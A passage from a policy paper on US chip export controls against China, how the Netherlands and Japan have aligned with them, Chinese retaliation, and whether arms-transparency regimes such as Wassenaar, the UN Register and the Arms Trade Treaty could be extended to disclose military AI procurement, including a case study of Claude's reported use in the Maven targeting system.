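Comparing China before and after 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls, because other things changed at the same time. Demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide after late 2022. Beijing was already paying companies to replace foreign technology, and from mid-2025 it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Low imports since then are partly China's own choice, so attributing them entirely to US policy would exaggerate the effect of the controls.

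More data would narrow the uncertainty, though for some links only the target state has it:

| Link | Data that would settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | The location of restricted chips after sale; Chinese factories' output and yield | Chipmakers, data centres, Chinese factories |
| Less computing power | Chips that Chinese developers own or rent, and how heavily they use them | Cloud companies, Chinese developers |
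| Weaker AI | Computing power behind each leading model, and results from similar developers with different access to chips | Developers, testing institutes |
| Less capable forces | Which AI systems units have in service, and how they perform in exercises | The PLA, perhaps foreign intelligence services |

The H200 sales of 2026 may allow a partial test of the third link, because only some Chinese companies received the chips. If the buyers' models improve noticeably faster than other companies' over the next year, that would be some evidence that a shortage of chips had slowed them. But the buyers were already among the richest companies in the industry, so researchers would have to compare each buyer's progress with its own earlier progress.

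## Evidence on whether supplier states act together

Refusing an export licence does not slow a military if another country fills the order, so the case for targeted controls depends on how closely other suppliers follow the United States. Since 2022 they have partly done so. The Netherlands and Japan now require licences for the newest chipmaking tools, but their companies have kept selling other tools and repairs to Chinese factories that the US government wanted to cut off.

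### Where the critical items come from

Five companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US congressional report of October 2025 that argues for tighter controls. The other critical items come from a few more places:

| Supplier | Critical products | Wassenaar member | Exempt from US rule on foreign-made tools |
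|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors, including Nvidia's | No | No |
| Netherlands | About 83 per cent of lithography sales | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Coating, etching and deposition tools; older lithography | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Yes | No |
| Germany | The optics in ASML's machines | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, etching and inspection tools | Yes | Not applicable |

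The last column refers to the foreign direct product rule of December 2024, which extended US licensing requirements to certain tools made abroad. The United States exempted 33 countries, but not South Korea, even though it has belonged to Wassenaar since 1996. Membership therefore doesn't guarantee that the United States trusts a supplier's own controls.

Taiwan is the only one of the six outside the Arrangement. It can't easily join because most members don't recognise it as a state and all 42, including Russia, would have to consent. Taiwanese and US rules narrow the legal gap this leaves. Taiwan's control list largely follows the EU's, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. Its main chipmaker, TSMC, depends on American tools, so US rules can apply to TSMC's exports.

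Taiwan's absence from Wassenaar matters more for information. Its officials aren't in the Experts Group, and Wassenaar's rules don't require Japan to warn Taiwan when Japan refuses a suspicious buyer. Such warnings can matter because a chip factory may not know who will ultimately receive its chips. In 2024, TSMC stopped shipments to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip matching one that Sophgo had ordered was found in a Huawei AI processor.

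### How the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States

The United States imposed export controls alone in October 2022. The rules immediately restricted American makers of chipmaking equipment, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling most of their products. American officials then pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules, and the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They never published a text, so outsiders can judge the understanding only by the national rules that followed.

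Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tool in March 2023 and put them into effect on 23 July. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's newest immersion machines, along with some deposition tools. ASML shipped some of these machines under existing licences until the end of the year. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two older immersion models that the United States had been controlling, and in April 2025 it added controls on some measuring and inspection equipment.

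Neither Japan's nor the Netherlands' rules name China. Japan requires individual licences for exports to China but offers simpler procedures for friendly destinations. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in May that the Netherlands has a country-neutral policy and judges each application on its merits (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He called the approach "surgical" and based on national security. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, writes that the Dutch government restricted ASML under US pressure, though both accounts may be true.

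### What China bought before and after

Chinese factories spent about $23 billion with the five large toolmakers in the companies' 2022 financial years, which mostly preceded the US rules. In 2024 they spent $38 billion, 66 per cent more. China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36 per cent of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

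The growth has since stopped in the annual figures. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese toolmakers' association, puts sales of chipmaking equipment in China at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025. These totals aren't limited to foreign suppliers, so they aren't directly comparable with the $38 billion. China's share of the world market fell from 42 to 37 per cent, mainly because Taiwan nearly doubled its purchases. In the first quarter of 2026, sales in China were 7 per cent higher than a year earlier (TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*).

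ASML's order book is a better guide than total spending to whether the Dutch and Japanese rules worked, because the rules covered only certain tools. Chinese orders for ASML's two most advanced immersion models fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and China's share of all the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent of units in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. The Dutch controls stopped the sales they targeted, and Chinese buyers turned to the next best machine. Some probably also bought early because they expected further restrictions.

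The substitution matters because the NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre-class chips, which SMIC produces for Huawei, though the House committee thinks the yield and efficiency may be much lower. The United States had required licences for this model only for shipments to certain advanced factories. Other Chinese factories could buy it to make less advanced chips, and the machine could later be used on a different production line.

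### Sales to listed companies

According to the House committee, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that the US government had placed on one of three restricted lists fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period, sales to these companies by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American toolmakers, so it plausibly took orders that they had to refuse. Such orders explain little of ASML's increase, because the committee says no American company challenges ASML in lithography. Two of the three lists also concern investment and military links, not exports, and the committee doesn't claim that any of the sales broke the law.

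American controls on named companies had gaps even without foreign suppliers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to companies already listed fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies the United States listed later rose by about $2 billion. From 2021 to 2024, BIS also approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications for licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and refused 22. The approved licences were probably for less advanced tools, but they make it harder for Washington to ask allies for a complete ban.

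The other large gap is in controls on repairs. The United States bars Americans from servicing tools in restricted factories that make advanced chips, unless BIS grants a licence. The committee found that no ally had imposed comparable limits on all tools and services. ASML runs a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025. The Dutch MP Hoogeveen asked in parliament whether a servicing ban would in effect force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma replied that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

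### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Companies also evaded CoCom's controls, even though it could veto individual sales. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The machines could move along nine axes, well above CoCom's limits, so the company described them to the Japanese authorities as a simpler model. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied their control computers.

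An employee of the trading firm involved reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They took the case seriously only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The size of that effect is uncertain because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

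Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan had already raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more enforcement staff, and Norway had closed the trading company.

American pressure only had to make Japan and Norway enforce a rule they had already agreed to, which their companies had broken. ASML and Tokyo Electron have sold their tools openly under national rules that permit the sales. Better enforcement wouldn't stop those sales, so Washington is now asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept a stricter rule, which is a larger demand. Supporters of the MATCH Act could cite the earlier case as proof that the threat of losing American business moves allies, but it doesn't show that the threat would make them accept a new rule.

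### US participation since 2025

The Biden administration spent years coordinating its controls with allies, but on 27 March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told staff that the bureau should "pivot away" from bodies such as Wassenaar and focus on competition with China. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) reported his remarks from a recording of the meeting. A month earlier, Kessler had told senators that diplomacy was an important part of effective export controls.

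The recording also clarifies the reports about travel to Wassenaar meetings. One official said the bureau had recently paused approvals of such trips. Kessler answered that he was reviewing whether they were a good use of money and had not formally rejected any request. The pause was not a ban, but a long enough pause has the same effect on a meeting. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has also held up staff travel more generally, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

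Kessler put the American lead over China at 18 to 36 months and didn't want to spend 12 of them in talks. He proposed instead that the United States decide which controls it wanted from allies and then "go and get it", with a plan in case they refused. The Dutch rules of 2023 took effect almost 11 months after the American ones, a delay equal to roughly a third to two-thirds of the lead he estimated.

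This approach appears to have achieved little. The main new European controls since then are the EU's 500-series entries, which came out of the Wassenaar discussions that Kessler considered less relevant. In Export Compliance Manager's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025), Thibault Denamiel of CSIS warned against also neglecting Multilateral Action on Sensitive Technologies, a smaller forum run with the State Department's help. That forum can discuss controls on Russia and China, which Wassenaar can't do well because Russia is a member.

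The United States hasn't withdrawn from multilateral coordination altogether. The lawyers Timura and Toussaint wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (January 2026) that BIS had reduced its coordination with allies but not ended it. Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* reports that a Commerce Department official said the United States isn't ready to think about replacing Wassenaar.

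Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, feared that allies would "increasingly hedge" towards China if the US bullied them (Export Compliance Daily, *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025)). The Dutch record doesn't support this so far. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, the same week its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026)).

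### The Dutch position in late 2026

The Dutch government says it shares its partners' general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but it objects to American law being applied to exports from the Netherlands and to a presumption that officials will refuse every licence for China. The second objection is partly legal. Sjoerdsma told parliament that, under the EU's dual-use regulation, policy must be country-neutral and an export control is not an export ban.

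The Dutch government's language hardened as the US bill approached a vote. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November trade minister Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament then warned American legislators in a letter that they risked undermining the technological lead they wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

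In June the Dutch minister declined to speculate about using European law against the US bill. By November the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, if the bill passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

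Money alone probably doesn't explain why the Dutch government now objects more loudly. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025, and has just reported record quarterly sales. The company has less to lose in China than it did two years ago. Who decides on Dutch exports seems to matter to the government at least as much as money.

### Chinese retaliation

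Allies that restrict exports to China also risk losing goods they buy from it. Since 2023 China has added critical minerals and the technology for processing them to its own control list. SIPRI points out that these controls have shown China in much more detail which foreign companies depend on its products, so each round of licensing can help it target the next threat more precisely.

Retaliation has changed policy in at least two cases. In one, the United States was the target and suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies as part of its 2025 truce with China. BIS issued the suspension on 10 November, six weeks after issuing the rule (Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025)).

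In the other case, the Dutch government issued an order on 30 September 2025 that gave it powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips in Nijmegen. The order was not an export control. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, and European carmakers soon faced shortages. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, after talks with Beijing and after China had begun to let shipments resume.

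Chinese pressure did not reverse the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. Both countries' rules still took effect on schedule, and the Dutch government later extended its own. China kept issuing some licences for the metals, whereas the stoppages of 2025 threatened to close car factories within weeks. This difference in severity probably explains the different outcomes better than the importance of the policies does.

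Other Chinese measures say less about chip controls because China had different complaints:

- **Japan.** China restricted exports after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, and also objected to what it saw as Japanese remilitarisation.
- **European companies, earlier in 2026.** China cited their arms sales to Taiwan, but SIPRI notes that it acted one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese companies over Russia.
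- **Fourteen EU entities, July 2026.** This response to EU sanctions hit the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Italian motor maker Lafert, among others. China also forbade foreign suppliers to pass Chinese dual-use items on to them, as Xinhua reported.

The July listing doesn't appear to have softened European policy on chips, since the EU added more chipmaking tools to its control list that autumn.

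China's October 2026 proposal to control 23 AI technologies does not name any allies. Exporters would have to register the listed items before shipping them, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The immediate burden would fall on foreign companies that want Chinese AI technology, and there is no sign yet that any government has changed its policy in response.

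A Chinese decree against foreign extraterritorial rules may matter more to ASML. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such rules. If the MATCH Act made ASML stop repairing machines in China, complying could put the company on that list. A Dutch rule with the same content might carry less of this risk, which gives the Dutch government a reason to keep control of the decision even where it agrees with the US government.

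### When alignment has held

Supplier states have aligned most closely on extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands has never let ASML ship to China. As with the SMIC order, no competitor could supply them instead, and the Dutch government could refuse under its own law. The states also aligned on the newest immersion machines once the Dutch had added them to their control list, defined by technical limits. Controls are harder to maintain when a tool has several suppliers, as Tokyo Electron's sales suggest, or when a ban covers one factory but a neighbouring factory can still buy the same machine.

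Dutch protests against the MATCH Act don't by themselves show that alignment is failing. Stronger evidence would be a Dutch or Japanese licence to send a listed tool to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, or a decision by either country to leave new tools off its control list after the United States had controlled them. The EU could also use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, against US chip rules. Toolmakers might start to redesign their machines to avoid American parts, which would slowly weaken US leverage.

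Data on sales to listed companies would give the earliest warning, but governments don't publish it, so the House committee had to ask the toolmakers. Its partial data for early 2025 show that sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to these companies fell below the 2024 level but were still above the 2022 level. The committee couldn't tell whether the decline reflected a change in behavior or only postponed deliveries.

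## What governments already disclose about military purchases

Governments do not publish which listed Chinese companies buy chipmaking tools, but many of them have reported arms exports to one another for decades. Information about a military purchase can leave the two parties to the deal, or pass between them, in three ways:

- An exporting state tells other states what it has sold or refused to sell.
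- A buyer tells the exporter or a licensing authority who will use an item and for what. This is end-user disclosure.
- A state reveals what its own forces have bought or built. Only an obligation to do this would be a procurement disclosure duty.

If the Indonesian army bought a control system for military drones from an Italian company, Italy would report the delivery to the other Wassenaar members, and the army might sign an end-user statement promising the Italian licensing authority not to resell the system. Neither step would oblige Indonesia to tell its neighbours anything. If the army bought the same system from an Indonesian company, there would be no export, so there would be no report or end-user statement.

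The US rule of November 2026 has increased end-user disclosure for AI hardware by requiring chip suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers. But the information goes to companies and US officials, not to other governments or the public.

### What Wassenaar members tell each other

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) sets out several kinds of notice, all about exports to non-member countries. Some of the contents listed below are suggestions, and members may add to them.

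| Event | What the other members learn |
|---|---|
| A member refuses a licence for an item on the basic dual-use list | Totals twice a year: destination country, item, number of licences and units, reason |
| A member refuses a licence for an item on the Sensitive List | Within 60 days: names of the consignee and end-user, stated end-use, reason |
| A member licenses or ships an item on the Sensitive List | Totals twice a year: destination country, item, number of units |
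| A member approves a Sensitive List sale that another member refused in the past three years | The approval, within 60 days |
| A member delivers conventional arms | Every six months: recipient country, quantity and, except for missiles, model and type |

The arms reports cover eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, military aircraft and drones, helicopters, warships, missiles, and small arms and light weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement's website still uses these categories.

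Members must report when they approve a sale that another member has refused, which lets governments see when a partner has undercut them. If Japan refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a company in a non-member state, Germany learns the company's name within 60 days. Germany may still approve an essentially identical sale, but it must then tell Japan and the other members. Because the notice follows the approval, Japan can complain but may be too late to stop the shipment. A footnote limits this rule to the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists, so members can undercut one another on most dual-use items without reporting it.

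Members treat everything they exchange as privileged diplomatic communication, so the Arrangement gives legislators and journalists no right to see even their own state's reports.

Members also share more general information about countries outside the Arrangement. An appendix lists suggested topics, such as a country's acquisition networks, sensitive end-users, "projects of concern" and the technology it still lacks. Members evidently find it useful to know what non-members' armed forces are buying, but none of the notices requires them to report their own purchases.

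### What the notices would show about military AI

The Wassenaar notices would reveal very little about a sale of AI chips, because the agreed list has no performance limit written for them.

If members added such chips to the basic dual-use list, they would report half-yearly totals of refusals but no figures on approved sales. They would report approved sales only if the chips were on the Sensitive List, and those reports would give only countries and quantities. An entry showing 5,000 chips for Malaysia, for example, would not show whether they went to a bank's data centre or the defence ministry's.

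Governments disclose even less about targeting software. The Munitions List covers some military software, so an exporter may need a licence, but the six-monthly arms reports cover only the eight categories of equipment. The drone category includes systems for controlling drones and receiving information from them, so software supplied as part of a control station might appear indirectly. But the report would identify the equipment's model, not describe what the software does. Two drones of the same model could have identical entries even if a pilot steers one and the other finds targets by itself.

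Neither a sale between two members nor a purchase from a country's own industry produces a notice. The United States obtains much of its military AI through domestic purchases.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, and its scope is wider than Wassenaar's. It asks every UN member to report its yearly exports and imports of seven types of major weapon, along with small arms. An import report already discloses procurement, since a state that reports importing 20 tanks is telling others what its forces have bought.

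The Register also invites states to report weapons they buy from their own manufacturers. *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a request for data from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, invites states "in a position to do so" to provide this information and describes it as voluntary. SIPRI interprets the same phrase in the Register's rules as a sign of a lower level of commitment.

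According to UNODA, 75 states, or 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members, submitted reports in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. In the early 2000s more than 110 states reported each year, but SIPRI counted only 39 for 2020. The two organisations may count reports differently, so the recovery since 2020 may be smaller than it looks.

UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade despite low participation, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. If Indonesia does not report an import from Italy, Italy's export report still records it. There is no such second record for weapons that a state buys at home, so if that state does not report them, no other government can.

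UNODA's total counts states that include national production together with those that report only trade. SIPRI (2020) found that few participants in the Register and similar instruments gave comprehensive and detailed information. Its case studies showed that many states had arms procurement data readily available at home and could have submitted it, so collecting the data does not seem to be the main obstacle for them.

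The Register has adapted to new weapons such as armed drones, but it has no category for software. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope again, following recommendations from the Secretary-General. Two months earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the Assembly's First Committee that it was sceptical of attempts to widen the Register because states had used it for purposes outside its scope.

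### Arms Trade Treaty reports

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 legally requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports each year. It does not require them to report weapons they buy from their own manufacturers. Article 13(3), which the Stimson Center (2025) reproduces, also lets governments leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, so a state could omit an import it considered too sensitive.

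The treaty has 118 parties, 115 of which had to report on 2025. By late August 2026, 70 of those 115 had done so, or 61 per cent, according to Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*. The rate for 2024 was 64 per cent at the previous year's conference, and late reports have since raised it to 69 per cent. That is still below the rate for 2015, the first year, which was 87 per cent.

The parties keep about 30 per cent of the 2025 reports from the public, leaving around 49 public reports, or 43 per cent of those due. Many contain little detail. Control Arms, a campaign group that monitors the treaty, judged in its statement *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) that only 23 per cent of parties had submitted a meaningfully transparent report for 2024. The ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) calls this the lowest share so far.

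The treaty's reporting rate is higher than the Register's. Legal duties may work better than requests, but the parties also chose to join the treaty, so they were probably more willing to report in the first place. SIPRI notes that key arms suppliers and recipients remain outside the treaty. The United States and Russia are among them.

The two systems also overlap, because parties can tick a box to share their treaty report with UNODA. For 2025, 41 of the 70 did so. If all 41 reports were entered in the Register, they would make up more than half of the 72 Register reports that Nijs counted for that year. The option spares officials from reporting the same sales twice, and it may explain part of the Register's recovery.

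### The Inter-American convention

The *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions*, an Organization of American States (OAS) treaty in force since November 2002, is the nearest existing model for a procurement disclosure duty. It covers weapons from both foreign suppliers and national production. A party must notify the OAS of the quantity and type of weapons acquired within 90 days of adding them to its armed forces' inventory. A party that acquired nothing during the year must report that too.

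For weapons made at home, a government may instead choose to give notice when it commits funds for the coming budget year, so other states would learn of the purchase before delivery. The United States had wanted to make advance notice of acquisitions compulsory, but Latin American governments objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions At a Glance*.

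Three provisions would limit what the convention revealed about military AI. It covers seven categories of weapon, similar to the UN Register's original ones, and none of them is software. It excludes prototypes and equipment under development or test unless they enter service, even briefly. It also lets states decide whether to report modifications to weapons they already own. An air force that bought 20 combat aircraft would have to report them, but could choose not to report software it later installed to let those aircraft choose targets.

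The parties could change the categories by amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the parties present at a conference and binds only those that ratify it. Unlike in Wassenaar, a single government could not block a software category, but it could refuse to be bound by one.

By September 2017, only 21 of the organisation's 35 members had signed the convention, and 17 had ratified or acceded to it. Sources disagree on whether the reports are public. The Arms Control Association writes that the organisation does not publish them. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the information on exports and imports as publicly available. The convention requires the organisation to pass information to the parties but does not mention publication, so the organisation may have published some reports without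 being required to.

### Proposals for military AI

A notice based on types and quantities works better for tanks than for AI. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that AI is usually part of something else. An army may acquire it in a new vehicle, in an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many systems share. One weapon may contain several AI components, for tasks such as navigation, combining sensor data and predicting when parts will fail.

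Goussac and Boulanin, writing for SIPRI, recommend that states build their commitments on responsible military AI into procurement, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. None of the three recommendations would require states to disclose their purchases.

Their second recommendation would make the most new information public. A defence ministry would publish acceptable error rates, testing requirements and the documents a supplier must provide. Other governments could then see the standards a product was supposed to meet, but not which products the ministry had bought or whether those products met them. The researchers struggled to establish how states apply their commitments when they buy AI, even after interviews and a closed workshop with officials and other experts.

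*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, distinguishes internal from external transparency. Internal transparency means that a military's own commanders and operators understand how a system works, while external transparency means that other states or the public can learn about it. Armed forces are much more willing to promise internal transparency, which requires no disclosure to outsiders.

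For the most dangerous uses, such as decisions about force, Marijan proposes a mix of legally binding commitments, voluntary measures and information exchanges. States could exchange information about how they test their systems, though governments worry about revealing too much detail even there. Marijan expects many military uses of AI to stay secret and aims for a "satisfactory level of translucency" in those that most affect global security.

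UN talks on military AI have also begun to cover procurement. In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly says that international law applies to the life cycle of military AI, including procurement. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), a brief based on remarks at a UN meeting in Geneva in June, recommends that states keep an inventory of the models in their military systems, with their versions, updates, providers and subcontractors.

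The inventory would be for the state's own use, and Argüello's wider cooperation package would not require governments to disclose sensitive capabilities. The inventory could still make later disclosure possible, since a defence ministry cannot report a model it doesn't know it has. Argüello expects most states to buy or license advanced military AI instead of developing it, so many of them will depend on suppliers for this information.

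Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any government has formally proposed a duty to disclose procurement within Wassenaar, because the plenary meets in confidence and a failed proposal may leave no public record. The 2011 rules contain no such duty. Goussac and Boulanin address their proposal for international discussion to forums on military AI, not to the export control regimes.

The existing rules let members send notices "which go beyond those agreed upon", so a member could already choose to report its own purchases of military AI without anyone's consent. The rules also provide for a continuing review of which arms the reports should cover. Requiring all 42 members to report military AI purchases would need consensus.

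### Why a disclosure duty might help

Supporters of transparency argue that it can warn of military build-ups. UNODA writes that information from states can serve as an early warning, allow preventive diplomacy and encourage restraint in producing and transferring arms. Wassenaar has a similar purpose. However, export reports are a poor way to detect a build-up based on domestic production. If a country adds 1,000 armed drones in a year, importing 100 and building 900, complete reports from every exporter would show 10 per cent of the increase.

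Software makes the problem worse because it is hard for outsiders to observe. According to UNIDIR, anyone with a phone can find open-source information on orders and deliveries of conventional arms. Satellites can photograph new tanks but not a better AI model installed in a command centre. Without disclosure, a rival may miss a real change or prepare for one that has not happened. Argüello bases the case for cooperation on this danger of miscalculation, so the argument does not require states to trust each other.

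There is less evidence that reporting systems give useful warning in practice. SIPRI concluded in 2020 that existing instruments did not provide enough information to fully assess global or regional armament developments. A duty to report on AI would probably give no better warning if the reports contained as little information.

Better information could also improve licensing decisions. Suppose a company outside the Arrangement orders advanced servers from Japan and says they are for weather forecasting. The Japanese licensing officer can check the company's statement and its known links with the armed forces. If the company's government had to name its suppliers of military AI, the officer might find the company on that list and ask what else it planned to do with the servers.

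Chinese purchasing notices once gave outsiders some information of this kind, but many are no longer online. A disclosure duty within Wassenaar would not bind China, so it could not replace them. It would be more useful for tracking sales between members, which current Wassenaar notices leave out, and for identifying companies in member states that might pass technology on.

The third argument is public accountability. Legislators can question a defence minister about a system only if they know the armed forces use it. Goussac and Boulanin stress that the contract determines what a supplier has to prove and who is responsible for certain failures, so questions asked at the time of purchase may have more effect than those asked after an accident.

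### Claude in the Maven system

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how little the public may know about AI in a military system. US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

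Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026), one of the war's worst known incidents.

No existing reporting system would have disclosed this purchase. American companies supplied American forces, so there was no export for Wassenaar members or Arms Trade Treaty parties to report. The UN Register and the Inter-American convention also cover domestically made weapons, but neither has a category for targeting software.

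Even a new disclosure requirement might not have revealed the use of Claude, because the model was a component of another company's product. A notice that listed only the main system would have named Maven and Palantir. To reveal Claude, the requirement would have to cover the models inside a system and any later replacement of those models.

A fuller notice would not have explained what happened at Minab, because investigators would need records of what the software recommended, which data it used and what the officers did next. Argüello's proposals for logs and decision records address that need more directly than a list of purchases.

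If the government had disclosed before the war which model Maven used and for which tasks, Congress and the public could have asked how the military had tested it and how much time officers would have to check each target. Journalists learned that Maven used Claude even though no rule required disclosure, so the gain from such a rule might be modest in the United States. It would probably be larger in countries where reporters and legislators have less access to the armed forces, provided that those governments reported honestly.

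## Obstacles to a duty to disclose military AI procurement

The Wassenaar rules allowed the United States to tell other members that Maven used Claude, but getting members to accept a rule requiring such reports would be much harder. Some obstacles apply to any weapon a state buys at home, and governments have argued about them at the United Nations since 1991. Others come from the way armed forces buy and update software.

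### A mandate limited to exports

Wassenaar's notices cover exports, so they do not apply to a targeting system that a defence ministry builds itself or buys from a domestic supplier, as the United States did with Maven.

Supporters of a duty can reply that reporting domestic purchases would serve the Arrangement's existing purpose of preventing destabilising build-ups of weapons. This is a fair reading of the founding document, but members would still have to agree to the change. The UN Register of Conventional Arms had the same gap, and UN members' attempts to close it are the best evidence of how governments respond to such proposals.

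### The attempts to expand the UN Register

According to *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997), the governments that set up the Register in 1991 expected to extend it later to weapons bought at home and weapons a state already has. Until then, the General Assembly "requested" data on imports but only "invited" data on domestic purchases. States that make their own weapons therefore don't have to be as open as states that depend on imports, as an expert group told the United Nations (2016).

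Kervers (1998) writes in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that some governments wanted the Register to include domestic purchases and holdings from the start, but most of the major arms producers resisted. Kervers, a Dutch diplomat, sat on one of the expert groups that review the Register. In 1994 such a group supported early expansion in principle but could not agree to give the new data the same standing as data on transfers. Experts from several countries feared for their countries' security. Some Western delegations also rejected compromises because they thought a weak rule would be hard to strengthen later.

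The 1997 group, with experts from 25 countries, considered four versions:

- Italy proposed adding both domestic purchases and holdings.
- Poland proposed adding only domestic purchases.
- Australia would have let states choose how much detail to give on both.
- Japan would have kept the data voluntary but introduced a standard form.

All four proposals failed, including Japan's, which would not have obliged anyone to report. Kervers writes that the security objections came mainly from the "non-Western nuclear-weapon States", which in 1997 presumably meant Russia and China, and from members of the Non-Aligned Movement. These governments questioned the Register's premise that openness makes states safer. Egypt had a different objection and would accept expansion only if the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction. Iran took a similar position. Egypt had not reported to the Register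 since its first year.

The Western producers had changed their position by then. Kervers lists 14 countries whose experts supported expansion without conditions, including the United States, Britain and France. In Hansard's *United Nations Register of Conventional* (1997), a British minister says the government wanted to put domestic purchases on the same basis as imports and exports. Twelve of the 14 countries now belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

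Later groups were no more successful. An expert report to the United Nations in 2003 discussed encouraging states to report domestic purchases voluntarily in the same format as transfers, and the 2016 group examined a proposal to give the two equal standing. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) write in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* that every expert group has discussed the question. Yet UNODA still describes data on domestic purchases as additional background information that states may provide.

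Voluntary reporting has also declined. An expert report to the United Nations in 2000 counted 29 governments that had reported domestic purchases at least once for 1992 to 1998. In 2022, Holtom and colleagues found only four. The first figure covers seven years and the second only one, so the decline is smaller than it looks, but there is no evidence that governments now report regularly.

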